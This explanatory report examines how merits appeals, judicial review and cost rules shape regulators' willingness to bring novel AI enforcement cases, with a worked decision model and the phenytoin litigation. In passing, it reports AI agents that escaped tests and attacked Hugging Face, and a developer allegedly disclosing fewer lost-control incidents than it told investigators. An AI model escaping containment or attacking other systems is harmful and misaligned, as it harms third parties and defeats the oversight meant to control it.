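# How appeal tribunals and cost rules affect regulators' willingness to bring new kinds of AI cases

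## How a regulator's case comes before a tribunal or court

Competition, privacy, consumer and financial regulators enforce the law against companies, and courts and specialist tribunals review what they do. In some countries a regulator can decide that a company broke the law and fine it, and the company can then appeal. Elsewhere the regulator has to sue and persuade a judge. Under either system, a regulator that loses has wasted years of work and may be left with a precedent that narrows its powers. In some systems it also has to pay the company's legal costs.

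That prospect matters most in a novel case, meaning an enforcement action that rests on a legal theory, power or set of facts no court has yet ruled on. Most cases against frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, are novel in at least one of these ways. The worry that appeals make regulators timid dates back to at least 2013, when the UK's Department for Business, Innovation and Skills published *Streamlining Regulatory and Competition Appeals*. It reported a complaint that the communications regulator Ofcom had become reluctant to make major pro-competition decisions because firms litigated so often. The department did not measure the effect.

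### One case from start to finish

Suppose a group of British newspapers complains to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main competition regulator, about an AI developer that also runs the country's dominant search engine. The developer trains its models on the newspapers' articles, and a newspaper can opt out only by disappearing from the search results. The newspapers argue that this breaks the Competition Act 1998, which bans companies from abusing a dominant position. No court has applied that rule to training data.

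The CMA's guidance on such investigations (2024) describes what happens next. Officials weigh the complaint against the agency's published priorities and check that they have legal grounds to investigate. They can drop the matter at this stage, in which case it never reaches a tribunal. If they open a formal investigation, they can demand documents, interview people and search premises. Once they think the evidence is sufficient, they send the developer a draft penalty and a statement of objections, which sets out their provisional findings and the supporting evidence. The developer sees the CMA's file and replies in writing and at a hearing. Decision-makers separate from the case team then either close the case or issue an infringement decision, which can include a fine and orders to change conduct. The European Commission's *Procedures in Article 101 Investigations* describes much the same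 sequence for cases about anti-competitive agreements, with an independent officer in charge of the hearing.

The developer could also settle, but it would have to admit the breach and give up its appeal to the tribunal. In return, the CMA would cut the fine by up to 40% in a case that does not involve a cartel, or by up to 25% if the developer settles after the statement of objections. A developer whose whole training method is at stake may decide the discount is not worth it, since an admission in Britain would encourage the same complaint elsewhere.

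The developer can appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist body that hears challenges to CMA decisions. If the tribunal agrees that the developer is dominant but thinks the CMA misjudged the harm to newspapers, it can cancel the decision, change the fine, substitute its own conclusion on some points or send the matter back to the CMA. The losing side may then seek permission to go to the Court of Appeal, and after that to the Supreme Court. Across 48 British regulatory and competition appeals between 2008 and 2012, the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills found that the first stage took a little over nine months on average and as long as 24 months in some cases. Further appeals added about a year. A company that appeals a Competition Act fine can also delay paying it.

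Remittal means sending a decision back to the agency to be taken again. The CMA would reopen its file, perhaps gather more evidence about the newspapers' losses, and decide again, and the developer could appeal the new decision too. JD Supra's *UK Government Launches Consultation Overhauling the CMA's Competition Regime* notes that successful challenges to the CMA's in-depth merger decisions typically end in remittal, which prolongs the uncertainty for the companies. The EU courts instead annul a decision and leave the Commission to choose whether to try again. According to the European Commission, it re-imposed a fine of about €376 million on the chipmaker Intel in 2023 for an abuse already established, and the EU's General Court then confirmed the Commission's power to do this but reduced the amount.

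Some of the British stages may soon change. On 17 July 2026, the UK government opened a consultation on competition enforcement and regulatory appeals (Jones Day, *UK Government Proposes Targeted Reforms to the Competition Redress and Enforcement Landscape*, 2026). The proposals would, in some circumstances, let companies see less of the CMA's case file (Clifford Chance, *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms*, 2026).

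### Who has to go to court

The newspapers' case follows the administrative model, in which the agency itself decides there was a breach and sets the penalty, and the company then appeals. The European Commission, the CMA and most European data protection authorities work this way. Under the court model, the agency must sue, and a judge or jury decides whether it has proved its case. American state attorneys general usually have to do this, as does the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission when it wants a court-ordered penalty.

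California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The case concerns an attack in July by OpenAI's experimental AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of money, surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The total penalty will therefore depend heavily on how a court counts violations. California's claims are still unproven, and it will get no remedy until a judge rules or OpenAI settles.

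An agency risks losing at different points in the two models. The Commission and the CMA make their decisions before any judge reviews them. The company then has to start any challenge, identify what is wrong with the decision and provide evidence for its view. If it does not appeal, the agency's novel theory takes effect without a court testing it. But when the agency loses, it does so after years of investigation and after publicly announcing the fine.

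An attorney general risks losing in court from the day of filing. A judge can reject the legal theory before hearing any evidence. If the judge lets the case proceed, the state still has to prove its facts and then defend the judgment on appeal. But an early dismissal costs less than an annulment after a full investigation, and a win at trial is worth more than an agency's own decision because a court has already accepted the case.

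### The tests courts apply, and who pays

An agency's chance of losing depends partly on the standard of review, the test a court or tribunal applies when deciding whether to overturn a decision. In a merits appeal, the tribunal decides for itself whether the agency was right, often with fresh evidence. Suppose the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined an AI developer for harming newspapers. The tribunal might hear the developer's economists, conclude that the newspapers lost little, and cancel the fine even though the CMA had followed every procedural rule.

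Judicial review is narrower and covers only whether the decision was lawful, fairly made and rational. A court might quash the CMA's decision because officials never let the developer respond to a crucial document, without forming a view on whether the developer abused its position. The narrower scope helps make judicial reviews shorter. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills found that merits cases at the Competition Appeal Tribunal lasted about 11 months on average between 2008 and 2012, compared with about four for judicial reviews. Part of the gap is due to the kind of case, since many of the judicial reviews concerned mergers, which companies want settled quickly.

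The EU system does not fit neatly under either heading. A company can challenge a Commission competition decision only on the grounds in the EU treaties, such as a breach of law or of an essential procedural requirement. But the General Court can also cancel, reduce or increase the fine, as Willkie's *Challenging decisions before EU courts* explains.

Deference is the weight a court gives to an agency's own reading of the law or its technical judgment. A judge unsure whether a company's testing environment was secure enough might accept the view of the agency's engineers, because the legislature gave the agency the job of judging security. British judges on judicial review are supposed to be especially slow to second-guess an expert regulator's predictions. Some deference survives in merits appeals. In a case between Vodafone and Ofcom, the tribunal accepted that a dispute might have no single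 right answer and was wary of overturning a result Ofcom had reached by a suitable method. In other merits cases it has demanded that a decision withstand "profound and rigorous scrutiny", so an agency that knows which standard applies may still not know how closely the tribunal will examine its decision.

A regulator that loses may also face an adverse costs order, which requires the losing side to pay some or all of the winner's legal costs. If the tribunal cancelled the fine in the newspapers' case, it might also order the CMA to pay half of what the developer had spent on lawyers and economists. Where costs follow the event, the starting point is that the loser pays, and the UK Supreme Court has refused to give public bodies a general exemption. Tribunals do not always make such orders. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills counted 30 telecoms appeals in which the Competition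 Appeal Tribunal could have made a costs order, and the tribunal had done so in five of them.

### What makes an AI case novel

Most of the law that regulators now use against AI companies predates large language models. The newspapers' imagined case extends a 1998 statute to training data. A privacy regulator similarly has to show that rules on collecting personal information cover a company that copied much of the public web. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on a general ban on unfair business practices and on public nuisance, the law on interference with rights that a community shares. It applies both laws to software agents that broke out of a test. Their general wording helps the state because it can cover conduct nobody foresaw, but it also lets OpenAI argue that the legislature never meant the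 laws to apply so broadly.

Cases are also harder to bring when AI development crosses borders. A developer may train a model in one country on data from many others and sell access to it worldwide. Under the CMA's guidance, the British ban on anti-competitive agreements covers agreements that companies carry out in the UK and those likely to have an "immediate, substantial and foreseeable" effect on trade there. It is unclear how a tribunal would apply those words to a model trained abroad, and a company can contest whether the ban applies before it has to defend its conduct.

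New statutes do not remove the uncertainty. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, but the Commission's AI Office has had power to enforce those duties only since 2 August 2026. The Act exempts research, and lawyers argue that this exemption covers the testing of unreleased models (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The exemption's scope already matters because the Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped from tests, though it says it is still assessing the companies' replies to its questions (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

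A regulator may find it harder to obtain the facts than to establish the law. A competition authority can learn about prices and market shares from customers and rivals, but only the developer has the logs of what its model did during a test. California alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 occasions on which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80, and that it still refuses to give details of them all. Constantin reported that the EU's AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests.

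This shortage of facts can hurt the agency again on appeal. If the tribunal accepts fresh evidence, the agency may have to defend its decision against material it did not have when it made the decision. In one British case about pay television, the parties filed more than 35,000 pages of submissions and evidence and relied on 41 witnesses. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills saw no sign that companies deliberately held evidence back, and companies told it that they often understand what matters only once they read the decision. That explanation is plausible for an AI developer, because a single test can produce so much data.

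### Why the defendant's money matters

A small company may accept a fine because it cannot afford to fight, but when a large company faces a large fine, even a weak appeal can be worth the cost. Google contested the Commission's 2018 decision on its Android phone software for eight years, until the EU's Court of Justice dismissed its last appeal on 2 July 2026. Google lost on nearly everything, but the General Court had cut the fine from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion, as Xinhua's *EU top court upholds 4.1-bln-euro antitrust fine against Google* (2026) recounts. That 5% reduction came to €215 million. For comparison, the British government estimated in 2013 that regulatory and competition appeals cost all the businesses involved £16.9 million a year.

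A large developer also has more at stake than the fine, because a ruling in one country can change what it may do in many others. The Court of Justice case *Alphabet and Others* arose from a fine that Italy's competition authority imposed on Google over a single app. The court held that a dominant company may break EU law by refusing to let another company's app work with its platform, even if the app could survive without that access. That reading now applies in every member state. A developer that expects a ruling of this kind on training data has reason to spend far more on a case than the fine at stake, while the agency has to pay for its side out of a fixed budget.

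### What companies gain from review

Appeals also correct regulators' mistakes. *Mapping Reversals* (Schrepel, 2025) found that the EU courts had at least partly overruled 27% of the cases that reached them from among the competition decisions the Commission issued under Margrethe Vestager, its competition chief until late 2024. Companies choose which decisions to challenge, so the error rate across all decisions could well be lower. The corrections can still be large. The General Court confirmed that the bank Credit Suisse had taken part in a currency-trading cartel, but it cut the fine from €83 million to €29 million because the Commission should have taken other data into account.

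Some company lawyers think British review is already too weak. In *UK Government Consults on Sweeping Reforms to the Mergers and Markets Regimes*, the law firm Paul, Weiss objected to a plan that would remove an internal check on the CMA's merger decisions and leave companies with only judicial review. It pointed out that the United States and Australia allow a challenge on the merits. The objection is stronger in a novel case, where the agency has no earlier judgments to guide it and later decisions may repeat an error in the first.

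The prospect of an appeal can also improve a regulator's decision. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills reported that several appeals had exposed clear factual mistakes by regulators, and reasoned that officials are less likely to make such mistakes if they expect a tribunal to examine their facts. An agency preparing a case about a failed safety test would have reason to hire engineers early and have them challenge its findings. Judicial review may encourage a less useful kind of care. The department warned that regulators facing it can put their effort into procedure and lengthy explanations to "JR-proof" their decisions.

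## How an agency weighs the risk of losing

A regulator with a novel case in front of it has to decide whether the case is worth the risk. Economists have modelled the same decision for private plaintiffs since the early 1970s. In the basic version, which Klerman and Lee describe in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), a plaintiff multiplies the damages by the chance of winning, subtracts the cost of a trial and compares the result with a settlement. A regulator also has to allow for long appeals, the company's legal costs and the harm from a bad precedent. A simple formula can include these:

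value = pB/(1 + r)^T − K − (1 − p)(λA + R)

- p is the chance that the agency's decision survives review.
- B is the benefit of winning.
- r is the yearly discount rate, which makes a later benefit worth less than an earlier one.
- T is the number of years the appeals take.
- K is what the agency spends on its own side of the case.
- A is the part of the company's legal costs that someone on the public side must pay if the agency loses.
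- λ (lambda) is the share of A that comes out of the agency's own budget, from 0 to 1.
- R is the harm from a bad precedent and lost standing.

On this model, an agency brings a case if the value is above zero.

### An invented example

This example uses invented figures for the newspapers' imagined complaint about an AI developer's training data. A win would be worth £20 million, and the appeals would last four years. The agency would spend £4 million, the developer's recoverable costs would be £6 million, and a bad precedent would do £1 million of harm. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the four-year delay reduces the value of a win to £13.7 million before the agency considers its chance of winning.

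| Chance of winning (p) | Share of costs the agency pays (λ) | Expected benefit (£m) | Own costs (£m) | Expected cost of losing (£m) | Value (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | −2.7 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 9.6 | 4.0 | 2.1 | +3.5 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0 represents a change in the cost rules. At λ = 1, the loser pays and nobody reimburses the agency, so an agency that loses bears the developer's full £6 million defence costs. At λ = 0, it bears none of them, because either each side pays its own lawyers or the finance ministry covers the bill. The developer spends the same amount on its defence in every case, so the rules change only who pays. That change alone is enough to make the agency bring a case it would otherwise drop.

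Raising p from 0.4 to 0.7 could represent a move from merits appeals to judicial review, greater deference, clearer law or better evidence. This adds £6.2 million to the value, compared with £3.6 million for changing the costs rule, because a higher chance of winning both increases the expected benefit and makes the agency less likely to have to pay the costs of losing.

To break even, the agency needs a 53% chance of winning if it has to pay the developer's costs when it loses, and a 34% chance if it does not. A routine cartel case with an 80% chance goes ahead under either rule. The costs rule changes the decision for cases between 34% and 53%, and many novel cases are likely to fall in that range because no court has ruled on their central point. A costs rule could therefore produce a chilling effect, in which an agency avoids justified action because it fears the consequences of losing.

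Delay can have the same result without any costs order. If the appeals took eight years, as Google's challenge to its Android fine did, the value of the case in the table's middle row would fall from +£0.9 million to −£0.9 million. A higher discount rate also lowers a case's value, and the rate may be high for AI because an order about a model does little good once the developer has replaced it. At 25% a year, even the case with a 70% chance of success falls slightly below zero. Delay does less damage if the company has to change its conduct while the appeal is pending.

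For simplicity, the formula does not discount the cost of losing, although the agency would also pay that after four years. Discounting it would raise the first result from −£2.7 million to −£1.4 million, and the agency would still drop the case.

### Reputation as the thing agencies protect

The example counts the public's gain as the agency's own, but the CMA does not keep the fines it imposes and must pay for its investigations whether or not they succeed. If agencies cared only about their budgets, they would bring hardly any cases.

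Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, offers another account of what regulators care about. His book *Reputation and Power* is a history of how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. Marginal Revolution's *Reputation and Power, a new theory of the FDA* (2010) says the book starts from the idea that the FDA tries to preserve and extend its reputation, for various political reasons. The American Prospect describes the book as a general theory of regulators, in which officials fundamentally seek the esteem of others. In work on the US Post Office, which adambrown.info quotes, Carpenter defined a bureaucratic reputation as a set of beliefs about an agency's capacity, held across many networks of people.

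Those people may judge the same case differently. A defeat over the newspapers' complaint could make judges and company lawyers think less of the CMA, while Parliament and the press might admire it for trying. Dropping the complaint could have the opposite effect. An agency therefore cannot assume that doing nothing has a value of zero. If inaction would damage the CMA's standing by the equivalent of £3 million, bringing a case worth −£2.7 million is the better choice.

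Reputation can therefore make an agency either cautious or bold, depending on whose opinion its leaders value most. The theory is hard to test because an observer can explain almost any choice afterwards by picking an audience that would have approved of it. The theory may also fit the FDA better than a competition authority. A drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell a medicine, whereas an authority that acts against an AI developer must defend its view in a court that may publicly reject it.

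### Who chooses the cases

An agency's staff and leaders may also want different things from a case. In his 1980 book *Regulatory Bureaucracy*, Robert Katzmann studied this at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Pitofsky, then an FTC commissioner, agreed with much of the book in his 1981 review, *Agency Structure, Case Selection, and Public Policy*.

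Katzmann found that until the late 1960s the FTC mostly reacted to mailed complaints, many of them forwarded by influential members of Congress. In a busy year it brought more than a hundred modest cases over price discrimination and distribution agreements. Pitofsky noted that these cases produced "visible and relatively prompt results" and kept the FTC out of long fights with giant corporations. In the formula's terms, K, T and B were all small. Fear of losing only partly explains why the FTC chose such cases. It also had no criminal penalties to use against price-fixing, an old Supreme Court decision suggested that it could not break up a monopoly, and its officials believed Congress wanted small cases.

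The FTC then began to look for serious problems in the economy and to sue the companies behind them. Katzmann reported that its 1973 case against the major oil companies took up 12% to 14% of the antitrust budget each year and was still at an early stage of exchanging evidence. K does not capture the full burden of a case that large, because the agency also gives up other cases that the same people could have brought.

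Katzmann also found that the FTC's lawyers and economists disagreed over which cases to bring, partly for career reasons. Lawyers wanted trial experience, which they could gain even from a case they lost. Economists thought their professional standing depended on opposing unnecessary interference in markets. Pitofsky doubted that the difference was so sharp, since many economists left for consulting firms that valued litigation experience. But he thought the economists' challenges had forced the lawyers to think their proposals through.

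The timing of credit and blame can encourage agency heads to take risks. Kovacic and Hyman (2016) argue in *Consume or Invest* that leaders get headlines and better job prospects when they announce a big case, while their successors deal with the result. They cite a study that put the median tenure of US presidential appointees at two and a half years. The appeals alone take four years in the invented example. A leader who expects to leave before the appeals end has little personal reason to worry about a costs order or a bad precedent, and may bring a case with a negative value for the sake of the announcement.

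The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to break up the eight largest oil refiners after Congress demanded action over petrol prices. It dropped the case in 1981, after eight years of pretrial work. Kovacic, who worked on the case for two years and later chaired the FTC, regarded it as doomed. The US Department of Justice had a similar experience with the computer company IBM. It sued in January 1969 and dropped the case in 1982, after a trial that lasted 700 days and produced more than 104,000 pages of transcript.

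In both cases the government gave up before a court had ruled against it, so the main error was to underestimate K. Kovacic and Hyman distinguish a calculated risk from a reckless gamble, and ask whether the agency checked beforehand that it had the people, evidence and legal basis to finish the case. They do not conclude that agencies should avoid difficult cases. Their argument also suggests that the chilling effect is likely to be limited. Harsh cost rules may worry career officials who will still be at the agency when it has to pay, but have little influence on a political appointee who will have left by then.

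### When a loss is useful

The example assumes that losing does £1 million of harm beyond the legal costs. But R can also be negative, meaning that the agency gains something from losing. With a 40% chance of success and full exposure to costs, the agency would break even only if losing brought it benefits worth about £3.6 million.

Losing a case may make the law clearer. Rod Sims, then chairman of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), told a lawyers' dinner that his agency should not win every case, because a perfect record would mean it was avoiding complex cases that served the public interest. According to SmartCompany, he said the ACCC should "be glad for the clarity gained and the lessons learned" when it lost. After losing a case about training data, for example, a regulator could stop spending money on that legal theory, and developers would know what they may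 do. But if the regulator loses because its evidence was weak and the court doesn't rule on the legal point, the law may be as uncertain as before.

A defeat can also prompt legislation. Depoorter (2013), in *The Upside of Losing*, argues that losing in court can be an especially powerful way to show the public how existing law harms particular people. If the judges say that the existing statute leaves them no choice, the pressure moves to the legislature. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), challengers to a Michigan law school's use of race in admissions lost in the US Supreme Court, but the backlash led Michigan's voters to amend the state constitution to restrict the practice.

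The ACCC has used its own defeats in this way. After it lost another merger case, Sims called for "a real rethink" of how Australia deals with mergers. Competition Policy International reported his argument that the ACCC won 85% to 90% of its court cases in other areas, so its "lousy" record on mergers was evidence of a fault in the system. The comparison gives his argument some support, but the ACCC may simply have been choosing or arguing its merger cases badly.

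How much harm a bad precedent does depends on the state of the law before the case. Depoorter points out that a litigant who challenges a well-established rule has little to lose, because defeat only confirms what courts had already decided. A regulator bringing a novel AI case often has more to lose. If no court has ruled on whether competition law covers training data, developers outside the case may be cautious while the question is open. A judgment against the regulator would settle it in their favour.

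NeJaime (2025), in *Before Losing*, warns against counting on the benefits of defeat. His earlier article, *Winning Through Losing*, described how gay rights campaigners turned lost cases to their advantage, and some later writers took it to mean that litigation carried little risk. He replies that the legal harm is real and the political gains are only possible. His example is *United States v. Skrmetti*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on gender-affirming care for minors, which strengthened similar bans in other states. He recommends that before suing, advocates consider what a loss would do to the law and whether they could make progress elsewhere afterwards. They can also reduce the damage by choosing a narrower claim or a court whose ruling reaches less far. A regulator could likewise challenge one developer's use of one kind of data before arguing that a whole training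 method is unlawful.

Public agencies have less freedom than campaigners to bring cases they expect to lose, because they spend public money and use the state's power against the defendant. Lina Khan faced this objection as chair of the FTC. The law blog *Notice & Comment* quoted her as saying that where current law might make a violation hard to reach, "there's a huge benefit to still trying". At a congressional hearing in 2023, a Republican member accused her of losing on purpose to persuade Congress to give the FTC more power. She answered that the FTC sued only where it believed a company had broken the law (Washington Times, 2023). Both statements can be true, because an agency can believe that conduct is unlawful and still expect a court to disagree. But legislators may not respond to a defeat as the agency hopes. Pitofsky recalled that after the FTC's activism of the 1970s, Congress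 considered sharply reducing the agency's powers, then settled on a compromise that left them almost intact.

An agency can also learn from its defeats. The FTC lost hospital merger cases for more than a decade before it began winning. Kovacic and Hyman credit its later success partly to research on the effects of earlier hospital mergers. That research raised p, the probability of winning, in later cases, but it took money and time that an agency under pressure to announce new cases may not set aside.

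### Why a high win rate can mislead

Sims's warning about perfect records suggests that an agency's success rate can be a misleading measure of its performance. Suppose two agencies receive the same 30 complaints. Ten have a 90% chance of success in court, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. One agency brings only the ten safest cases and can expect to win nine, a success rate of 90%. The other brings all 30 and can expect to win 19, or 63%. The second agency looks less competent, although it can expect to win more than twice as many cases. It can also expect to lose eleven, and whether the extra wins justify those losses depends on the consequences of losing.

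Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, gave the classic account of why the cases that reach judgment are not a random sample of all disputes. They imagined disputes arranged along a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Each side knows the standard but estimates its own case's position with some error. The parties go to trial if

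P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J

P_p is the plaintiff's estimate of its own chance of winning, and P_d is the defendant's estimate of the plaintiff's chance. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the sum in dispute. The two sides go to trial when they disagree about the odds by enough to outweigh what they would save by settling.

Disagreements of that size are most likely in close cases. In an example from Klerman and Lee, the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the legal standard and so expects a 50% chance of winning. The defendant's estimate of the facts is one standard deviation more favourable to the defence, which puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If the case is clearly weak, the same difference over the facts might give estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, and the parties have little reason to fight. Clear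 cases therefore settle, leaving the close ones for trial. As both sides become better at predicting the result, the plaintiff's win rate moves towards 50% whether the law favours plaintiffs or defendants, provided that the two sides have equal amounts at stake.

Later research has supported the general point better than the figure of 50%. Klerman and Lee describe a study of medical malpractice claims in which experts reviewed the files of both settled and tried cases. Claims involving a real medical error went to trial 10% of the time, and other claims 23%. A study of New York injury claims, by contrast, found little or no difference between the value of settlements and trial awards. Most studies of win rates do not find 50%, but most also cannot test the prediction properly because they lack information about settled cases or about what each side had at stake.

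The 50% figure is a poor guide to regulators' results, because regulators do not bargain only over money and, under the administrative model, the company decides whether a case reaches court. But their results still depend on which cases get there. *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* (2024), a study of court opinions on American family and medical leave, builds on the idea that parties who are often in court settle the cases they expect to lose and fight those they expect to win. The judgments that shape the law then come disproportionately from cases that favoured those parties. An AI developer can do the same, and knowing its own systems better than the regulator does helps it predict which cases it would lose. If developers settle when the evidence against them is strong, a regulator's record in court will make its cases look weaker than they are overall.

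Win rates still provide some information about the law and the quality of cases. Klerman and Lee argue this against Priest and Klein, who thought selection was too strong for anyone to draw such conclusions. They cite a study of American employment discrimination claims based on the prediction that people would bring weaker cases during recessions because dismissed workers had more trouble finding new jobs. The plaintiffs' win rate did fall in those periods. Changes in one agency's record may likewise reveal more than a comparison between agencies. If a regulator's win rate rose after a costly defeat, better preparation could explain it, but caution would be the more likely explanation if the regulator had also stopped opening novel cases.

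## British appeals: full rehearing or judicial review

In Britain, an agency's chance of winning depends partly on which statute it uses. Parliament has chosen the standard of review separately for each regime, and the standard does not depend on the size of the penalty. Fines under the Competition Act 1998 and the Online Safety Act 2023 can both reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. A company can appeal a Competition Act fine on the merits, but it can challenge an online safety fine only on judicial review grounds.

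| Type of decision | Who reviews it | Standard of review |
|---|---|---|
| Competition Act 1998: breaches and fines | Competition Appeal Tribunal | Merits appeal |
| Enterprise Act 2002: mergers and market investigations | Competition Appeal Tribunal | Judicial review |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024: rules for the largest digital companies | Competition Appeal Tribunal | Judicial review, but a merits appeal for fines |
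| Communications Act 2003: Ofcom's telecoms decisions | Competition Appeal Tribunal | Judicial review since 2017, merits appeal before |
| Online Safety Act 2023: fines and enforcement decisions | Upper Tribunal | Judicial review |
| Data protection law: fines and enforcement notices | First-tier Tribunal | Merits appeal |

In data protection appeals, the First-tier Tribunal can reopen the regulator's findings of fact and decide that the regulator should have used its discretion differently. The facial recognition company Clearview AI appealed to this tribunal against a British privacy fine.

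An agency with more than one power can sometimes choose the standard of review by choosing which statute to use. Suppose the CMA wants the AI developer in the newspapers' imagined complaint to let publishers refuse to have their work used for training without disappearing from search results. If it fines the developer for abusing a dominant position, the developer can contest every finding of fact on appeal. Under the 2024 Act, the CMA could instead designate the developer as having "strategic market status" in search and impose rules on its future conduct. The developer could challenge the designation and the rules only by judicial review. The CMA would lose the chance to punish past conduct, but its decision would be harder to overturn.

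### What happens in a merits appeal

A company appeals under the Competition Act by filing a notice that sets out the errors of fact or law it sees in the decision. A panel of three usually hears the case, with legal, economic and business experience among its members. Both sides can bring evidence that was not in the CMA's file, and their lawyers cross-examine the other side's witnesses and experts.

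These hearings can become very large. The pay-television appeal in the dispute between the broadcaster BSkyB and Ofcom involved more than 35,000 pages of paperwork and 41 witnesses, of whom 14 were experts and 25 gave evidence in person. It lasted about two years, according to the UK government's *Streamlined appeals system to support growth* (2013). The appeal arose under communications law, which at that time also let companies appeal on the merits.

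If the tribunal sets aside the CMA's decision, it can make any decision the CMA could have made, but a merits appeal is not a completely fresh trial. *Pfizer Incorporated & Anor v The Competition and Markets Authority* (Green, Snowden and Zacaroli, 2026), a Court of Appeal judgment on drug prices, repeats the court's earlier description of the CMA's decision as the "starting, middle and end point" of the appeal. The tribunal must ask whether that decision was right, on the grounds the company has raised, and whether any error affected the result.

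The same rule prevents an agency from changing its theory during an appeal. The CMA's predecessor, the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), found that the cigarette maker Imperial Tobacco had agreements with retailers that tied the prices of its brands to those of a rival. During the appeal, witnesses denied that the agreements had worked as the decision described. The OFT conceded that it had described them too narrowly and asked the tribunal to find a breach on a broader version of the case. The tribunal refused in 2011 and set the decision aside.

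This risk is greater for an agency with a novel case, because it must commit to an account of the harm before anyone has tested it in court. If the CMA's decision said that AI training had cost the newspapers advertising income, but the hearing showed that they had lost subscribers instead, the CMA could not simply change its case to one about lost subscriptions.

The CMA has more freedom in how it proves its theory. In unfair pricing cases, the Court of Appeal has accepted that competition authorities may choose among several economic methods and need not use more than one. But if the company offers a different method or other evidence, the CMA must evaluate it fairly. An AI developer with a large team of economists can therefore create considerable work for the CMA by proposing alternatives.

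The Court of Appeal hears appeals about whether there was a breach only on points of law. It will overturn the tribunal's view of the facts only in extreme cases, for example if no reasonable tribunal could have reached it. Green and colleagues gave a practical reason for this restraint: the tribunal's members have economic and business skills that an appeal court may lack. A regulator that loses on the facts in the tribunal will therefore usually have to accept the result. It has a better chance on appeal if the tribunal misunderstood what the regulator decided, because the Court of Appeal treats that as an error of law. The CMA won the phenytoin case on this point.

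### The phenytoin case

Phenytoin is an old epilepsy drug. Its effective dose is close to a harmful one, so clinical guidance recommends that patients who are stable on one manufacturer's capsules stay on them. Pfizer made phenytoin capsules and sold them as Epanutin, under a scheme that controlled the prices of branded medicines.

In September 2012, Pfizer sold the right to market the capsules to Flynn Pharma for £1. Flynn dropped the brand name, which took the drug out of the price scheme. Pfizer kept making the same capsules in Germany and delivering them to the same British wholesaler, but the price of the most common pack rose from £2.21 to £59.53. The National Health Service (NHS) spent £2.3 million on the capsules in 2012 and £50 million in 2013. Three years before the deal, a Pfizer employee had used the words "doesn't feel right" in an email about a similar plan they had considered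 with another company.

The Department of Health complained within a week of the sale. In December 2016, the CMA found that both companies had abused dominant positions by charging unfair prices. It fined Pfizer £84.2 million and Flynn £5.2 million, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. The price of the most common pack fell from £54 in December 2016 to £9.14 in April 2017. The NHS therefore got much of the benefit of the case before any court had reviewed it, and the long litigation that followed mainly concerned the fines and the law.

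The companies appealed. In its first judgment, in 2018, the tribunal agreed that both companies were dominant but found that the CMA had not done enough to show that the prices were unfair. The CMA had relied mainly on comparing the actual price with a measure called Cost Plus, which adds a reasonable profit to the cost of supplying a product. The tribunal thought the CMA should have looked more closely at the price of phenytoin tablets, which contain the same drug. It also criticised the CMA for valuing the capsules' medical benefits at zero, even though they helped a significant number of patients.

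The tribunal sent the question of abuse back to the CMA, without saying that a fuller analysis would lead to a different answer. In 2020, the Court of Appeal accepted some of the CMA's objections but agreed with the tribunal that the CMA had not properly examined the tablets and the medical benefits. The first appeal also led to a separate dispute over legal costs, which went to the Supreme Court.

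The CMA investigated again and reached the same conclusion in July 2022. It fined Pfizer about £63 million and Flynn £6.7 million. The companies appealed again.

In November 2024, the tribunal set aside the second decision as well, with much harsher criticism. It held that the CMA had made up its mind in advance, had looked only for evidence against the companies and had in effect required them to prove their innocence. But it used its power to make the decision itself rather than send the case back for a third investigation. It found that the companies had "gouged" the market and imposed almost the same fines, with a 1% reduction for Pfizer.

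Both sides appealed to the Court of Appeal. Pfizer and Flynn argued that the tribunal had made its new decision unfairly, and the CMA argued that its own decision should have stood. The court accepted both arguments in June 2026.

Green and colleagues compared the CMA's decision with the tribunal's account of it and found that the tribunal had criticised the agency for errors it had not made. The tribunal believed, for instance, that the CMA had treated every price above Cost Plus as automatically unlawful, when the CMA had actually relied on the lack of any commercial reason for such a large and sudden increase. The tribunal had also ruled that the CMA should not have considered whether the companies knowingly exploited their market power, but then relied on the same factor in its own decision. The judges also rejected the finding of bias.

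The tribunal's replacement decision failed for a different reason, which was that neither side had had a chance to comment on how it judged the value of the capsules. The tribunal had imagined a patient who paid for them personally, had a family doctor's medical knowledge and earned well above the average income. It also lacked evidence on some points it considered important, and filled the gaps with assumptions that it thought favoured the companies. The judges held that the tribunal should first have explained why it was setting the CMA's decision aside, and then let everyone argue about what to do next. If it was inclined to find against the companies again, it should have warned them, as the CMA has to do with a statement of objections.

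The tribunal can still replace an agency's decision, and can do so quickly when the error is small, such as an arithmetic mistake. But after finding faults as serious as those it alleged here, it would need new submissions and probably new evidence. Replacing the decision would then save less time than it seems to, because the tribunal would have to repeat much of the CMA's work.

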